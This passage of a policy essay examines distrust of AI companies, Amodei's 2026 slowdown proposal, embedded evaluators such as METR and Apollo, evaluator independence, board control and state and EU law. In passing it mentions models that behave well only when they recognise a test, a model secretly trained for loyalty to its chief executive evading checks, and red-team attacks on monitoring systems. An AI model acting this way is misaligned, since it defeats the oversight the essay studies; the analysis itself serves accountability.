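Two smaller studies are closer to the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and frontier developers in August and September 2025. They most often raised concerns about concentrated power and about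 progress that speeds up out of public view. Neither result distinguishes distrust of the people who control AI from the belief that no one, however trustworthy, should have that much power.

### How the September proposal was received

By late August 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had a "crisis of trust". In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, he said people believed companies and governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He also thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

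On 12 September he asked the same public to support slower development, with outside evaluators, coordination between rivals and eventually an international agreement. The heads of three competitors endorsed the idea, but by the third day critics had broken up this "fragile unity", according to the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). The article's headline also includes the phrase "no one trusts AI companies".

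The objections Olson collected have less to do with honesty than the headline suggests. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. This is ordinary distrust, since it assumes that the companies' stated reasons are not their real ones. The suspicion was easy to hold because Anthropic was about to file for a share sale that many expected to be the largest ever.

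Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere, though the plan would be good for Amodei's business in the long term. Baker's complaint was "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence", so a more trustworthy Amodei would not have satisfied him. This complaint is close to Pettit's objection to the kindly master.

Other opponents had a commercial interest. Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese start-ups make most of the best ones, and some American companies use them to save money and to avoid depending on a frontier developer. Olson expected many of these companies to revolt if new rules restricted Chinese models. They would have had the same reason to resist even if they had believed everything Amodei wrote.

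### What stopped a binding slowdown

Developers could slow down on their own, and some did for a few weeks. Only the government could make all of them slow down, and it did not. Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The House of Representatives was in recess until November. At the end of September, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary measures instead, including independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on best practice, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. On 30 November, Amodei was still proposing a speed limit.

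Even if everyone in Washington had trusted Amodei completely, Trump would still have worried about China. That worry would have shrunk if China had offered to slow down too, but Trump had also dismissed the fears about AI as a hoax, so he would still have had little reason to give up anything to avoid the danger.

If Trump and his advisers had been as worried about extinction as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is, distrust of Anthropic would have been a reason to write the rules without its help, but hardly a reason to have no rules. They would also have had a much stronger motive to seek an agreement with Beijing, since in the models of competition, two rivals need less trust in each other the more they fear the technology.

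On this reasoning, disagreement about the risk did the most to stop the proposal, followed by competition with China and then distrust of the proposers. The ranking is tentative because it relies on what politicians said in public, and a president might well mention China when his real reason was the stock market, which dipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay. Researchers also disagreed. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% thought a faster pace would be best, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In October 2026, almost 40% of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

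Distrust may also partly explain why people disagree about the risk. Companies know more about their systems than anyone else does, so their warnings ought to be informative. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that the next models will be seriously dangerous, and that a company would issue a warning 80% of the time if they were and 20% of the time if they weren't. Hearing the warning should raise her estimate to 31%. If she thinks the company would issue it either way, because fear is good for business, her estimate stays at 10%. Her disagreement with the company about the risk would then come from distrust of the company rather than a different view of AI. People with nothing to sell could give warnings that are easier to trust, but they know less about unreleased models.

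### When distrust helps

Many Americans both distrust AI companies and want them restrained. According to El Balad's account of the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 51% must both distrust the leaders and want the companies to stop or slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development.

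In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. Many people want both, as 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China. Distrust of the government doesn't seem to have put people off regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expect federal rules on AI not to go far enough, and 27% expect them to go too far.

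The effects of distrust depend on who distrusts whom. A voter who distrusts Altman may demand a law, while an official who distrusts him may refuse to discuss one that he supports. Distrust between countries is probably more harmful, because no higher authority can impose terms on them. The United States and China matter most to a global agreement, but in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

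Sacks is the closest example of someone rejecting acceptable terms purely out of distrust, but he thought the companies could slow down without the government's help, so it isn't clear that he wanted what they were offering. By contrast, Musk and Altman endorsed the same proposal four months after facing each other in court. Endorsing it required little of them, but it shows that rivals who think each other dishonest can at least agree in public.

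### Mistakes in both directions

Misplaced trust can be as dangerous as misplaced distrust. If a government had put off a law in 2023 because Anthropic promised to pause, it would have lost the protection of that promise in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote it.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes compare. A government is considering an agreement that depends on a company's word. If the company keeps its word, the risk of catastrophe falls by 4 percentage points. If it cheats, the risk rises by 2 points, because legislators have relaxed and more careful rivals have slowed down. The agreement is worth making if the company has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping its word.

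Suppose the true chance is 60%, but the government thinks it is 25%. It refuses, and gives up an average risk reduction of 1.6 points. If the true chance is 20% and the government thinks it is 50%, it agrees, and adds an average of 0.8 points to the risk. Unjustified suspicion does more harm in this example, but unjustified trust would do more if being cheated added enough to the risk.

Inspection makes both mistakes less likely to matter. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to limit the added risk to half a point, the agreement is worth making whenever the company is more than 11% likely to keep its word, so even the suspicious government should sign. But the government has to believe the inspectors. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible evaluator, and Olson reports that sceptics in the industry object to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR. He adds that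 many safety organisations employ former Anthropic and OpenAI staff, use those companies' models for free and take money from donors who worry about extinction. METR has published unflattering findings about OpenAI, but those findings won't reassure a competitor who suspects METR of favouring Anthropic.

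## Inspection and formal checks on developers

If outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promises, they have less need to know whether its chief executive is honest. How much less depends on what they can see, whether they can publish it, and whether anyone has to act on it.

### What Amodei proposed

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to admit a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He considered this the key step toward being able to verify any promise to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they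 should have "editorial independence".

Evaluators used to have much less freedom. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, this wasn't an audit. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. By early 2026, the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were letting METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company still decided which of its private information METR could publish.

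### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In private, both companies at first asked for tougher terms. Two anonymous sources familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods and conclusions. But it partly confirmed the account by saying that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators new to the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information.

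Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR was starting to get employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will act more as a consultant than an inspector, since it will help to debug models during training and write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

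The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The METR details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The Apollo details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

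| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything it can't technically share, or that would endanger security or intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the protected categories | OpenAI selects the staff |
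| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is useful because readers would learn that OpenAI chose not to answer a question.

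Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed.

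OpenAI has therefore kept only part of Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". He set no deadline, and OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so he may still keep the rest. Anthropic has come closer to giving such access, but only to METR. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has delivered everything it promised, because even a company with no misconduct to hide has intellectual property to protect.

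Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the legislation would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The difference suggests that Amodei is willing to accept a longer wait if his rivals must accept it too.

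### One promise, checked three ways

A company might promise to test each new model before its own staff use it, because staff may give an untested model access to the company's code and computers, where it could do serious damage long before any customer saw it.

The company then states on its website that it tested its latest model before internal use. The statement can be true and still mislead. The company may have tested the finished model after its engineers had already been using an earlier version for a month. The tests may have lasted an afternoon, or they may have given alarming results that the company ignored.

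An auditor who reads the company's documents can compare the date of the test report with the date staff first got access, read what the testers found, and see who approved the model. That would expose all three tricks, provided the company gives her the right documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted one. The reviewers still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they warned that their methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

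An embedded evaluator depends less on what the company chooses to hand over. She can search the server logs for the first use of the model, ask an engineer at lunch when he started using it, and run the test again herself. METR and Redwood Research benefited from going back when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after pointing out gaps in the earlier set.

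Even an embedded evaluator will miss things. If an executive tells an engineer in person to skip a test, no log records it. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test. There is also far too much to read, so the investigators at OpenAI had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

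This example uses invented numbers to show how useful each check is. Suppose a company that kept its promise would always get a clean report, and you think there is a 70% chance that the company did keep it.

| Check | Chance of a clean report if the company broke its promise | Your confidence in the company after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | 90% | 72% |
| An audit of documents | 50% | 82% |
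| Continuing access | 15% | 94% |
| Continuing access, but the evaluator keeps quiet about half of the breaches she finds | 57.5% | 80% |

The evaluator in the last row sees much more than the auditor who only reads documents, but a clean report from her is slightly weaker evidence. So better access is of little use to the public if the evaluator has a reason to keep quiet about problems.

### Who pays and who chooses

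METR is funded by donations. It says it has never taken money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies it studies. It says its highest priority is to make its assessments accurate and impartial, and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and could end its arrangement with METR at any time. METR also receives free credit worth a lot of money, although Gyges is sure that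 METR would never sell it.

The charge about METR's funding is more complicated. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the money came from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR but admits having no proof.

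Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes similar accusations by another blogger, which Protos did not verify. In replies quoted in the article, Dustin Moskovitz, the investor whose fortune funds much of Coefficient's giving, said that his Anthropic shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient.

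METR has published findings that embarrassed both of its main subjects, OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026, before it criticized OpenAI's monitoring, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. An evaluator under the developers' control would be unlikely to publish such findings. But readers can't tell from METR's published work whether it left anything out.

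The best evidence of pressure comes from METR and Redwood themselves. They said they stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. This suggests that the power to choose the evaluator matters more than friendships or donations, because even an evaluator with no friends in the industry would have the same fear if the company could decline to invite her back.

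An experiment with pollution auditors supports this. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) arranged for auditors to be assigned to a random group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment therefore improved the auditors' honesty without selecting more honest people. However, it changed several things at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from factories, and a model's hidden aims are harder to check than a factory's emissions.

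AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, also has a standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that it has many gaps. The standard doesn't cover recent employment at the company, past consulting or a pending job offer, and an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and evaluates the company with money from their father's charity while she offers him a job there.

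After the Enron scandal, the US Congress dealt with a similar problem in accounting. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or finance chief, the audit firm can't audit that company for a year. The partner in charge of an audit must also hand it over after five years. Developers could adopt both rules now. Finding enough qualified replacements would be harder, since few people understand frontier models and most of them have worked with the developers.

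### Who can dismiss the chief executive

An inspector who finds a problem still needs someone with the power to fix it. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic because banks get far bigger teams, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Even large teams may not get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had not made it resolve them in time.

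Embedded evaluators can't order anyone to do anything. Inside a company, only the people who can dismiss the chief executive can overrule him.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its head | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority, and shareholders choose the rest |
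| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent company | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes |
| Meta | The board, formally | Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes |
| xAI | The board, formally | Musk, who controls the company |

Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a safety committee of its foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. This power is strong on paper, but nearly all of the foundation's directors at the time also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were hardly separate checks. OpenAI's directors also know that when their predecessors dismissed Altman in 2023, staff and investors brought him back.

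The members of Anthropic's trust own no shares, so they wouldn't lose money by slowing the company down. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Nobody knows whether the trustees would prevail in a dispute with Amodei, because there has been no public attempt to remove him. If most of the staff threatened to leave with him, the trustees might have to back down, as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

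An outside inspector would be most useful at Meta and xAI, where the chief executive could replace any directors who opposed him.

Directors and trustees have the power that evaluators lack, but an executive can keep an embarrassing test result from them. An easy improvement would be for METR to brief Anthropic's trustees, and for OpenAI's assessors to brief the foundation's safety committee, without executives present.

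### What the law can compel

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily, and they could change their minds, as Anthropic did about its pledge to pause. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary measures that Trump and technology executives agreed on in September 2026, doesn't stop them from doing so. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it doesn't settle how independent evaluations should work.

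California can compel more through SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models, so a company that lied about having tested a dangerous model might be breaking the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic at its March 2026 rate. The law also gives no outsider the right to inspect developers.

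In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet upheld these allegations. A lawsuit lets the state demand private emails and question executives under oath, which METR can't do, but a suit like this comes after the accidents.

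Illinois's audit law addresses part of that problem by requiring large developers to undergo outside audits, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Like any audit, these are weak if the company can choose a friendly auditor or decide which records the auditor sees.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the company restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $600 million for Anthropic at its March 2026 revenue rate. The Commission has less power over a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California, because most of the duties begin when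 a company puts a model on the European market. Companies could therefore evade European inspectors most easily before release, when several of the 2026 accidents happened.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or deploying it internally. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that states should be free to go further than Congress. Complying with the law wouldn't protect a company from liability for harm, which partly answers the complaint that he had left out liability in September. Mowshowitz agrees with him on liability but doubts that anyone can write rules for risk assessments that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate scaling policy.

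### What inspectors can't see

Nobody can inspect an executive's intentions, and he may not know himself whether he would seize power until he has the chance.

Inspectors could find some preparations for a power grab, but only if they looked for them specifically. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If a chief executive had secretly trained a model to be loyal to him, the model would be doing what he intended, so it might pass that investigation. To catch it, evaluators would need to check whose instructions the model follows when its users' interests conflict with its maker's. They would also need to see all the training data, but Apollo will see only the data OpenAI considers relevant.

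Inspection also gives power to the inspectors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam's business gives him an interest in light regulation, but he has a point. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials can put pressure on a developer that refuses their demands. A government with the power to block models could use that power to make a developer remove a safeguard against surveillance or train a model loyal to the president.

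Inspectors need to be checked too, and so do the people who check them. The practical response is to have several inspectors, such as a non-profit, a state auditor and the European Commission, that answer to different people. Suppose two inspectors each have a 30% chance of missing or hiding a serious breach. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 9%. If the same donor, company or president can influence both, that chance could be as high as 30%, the same as with one inspector.
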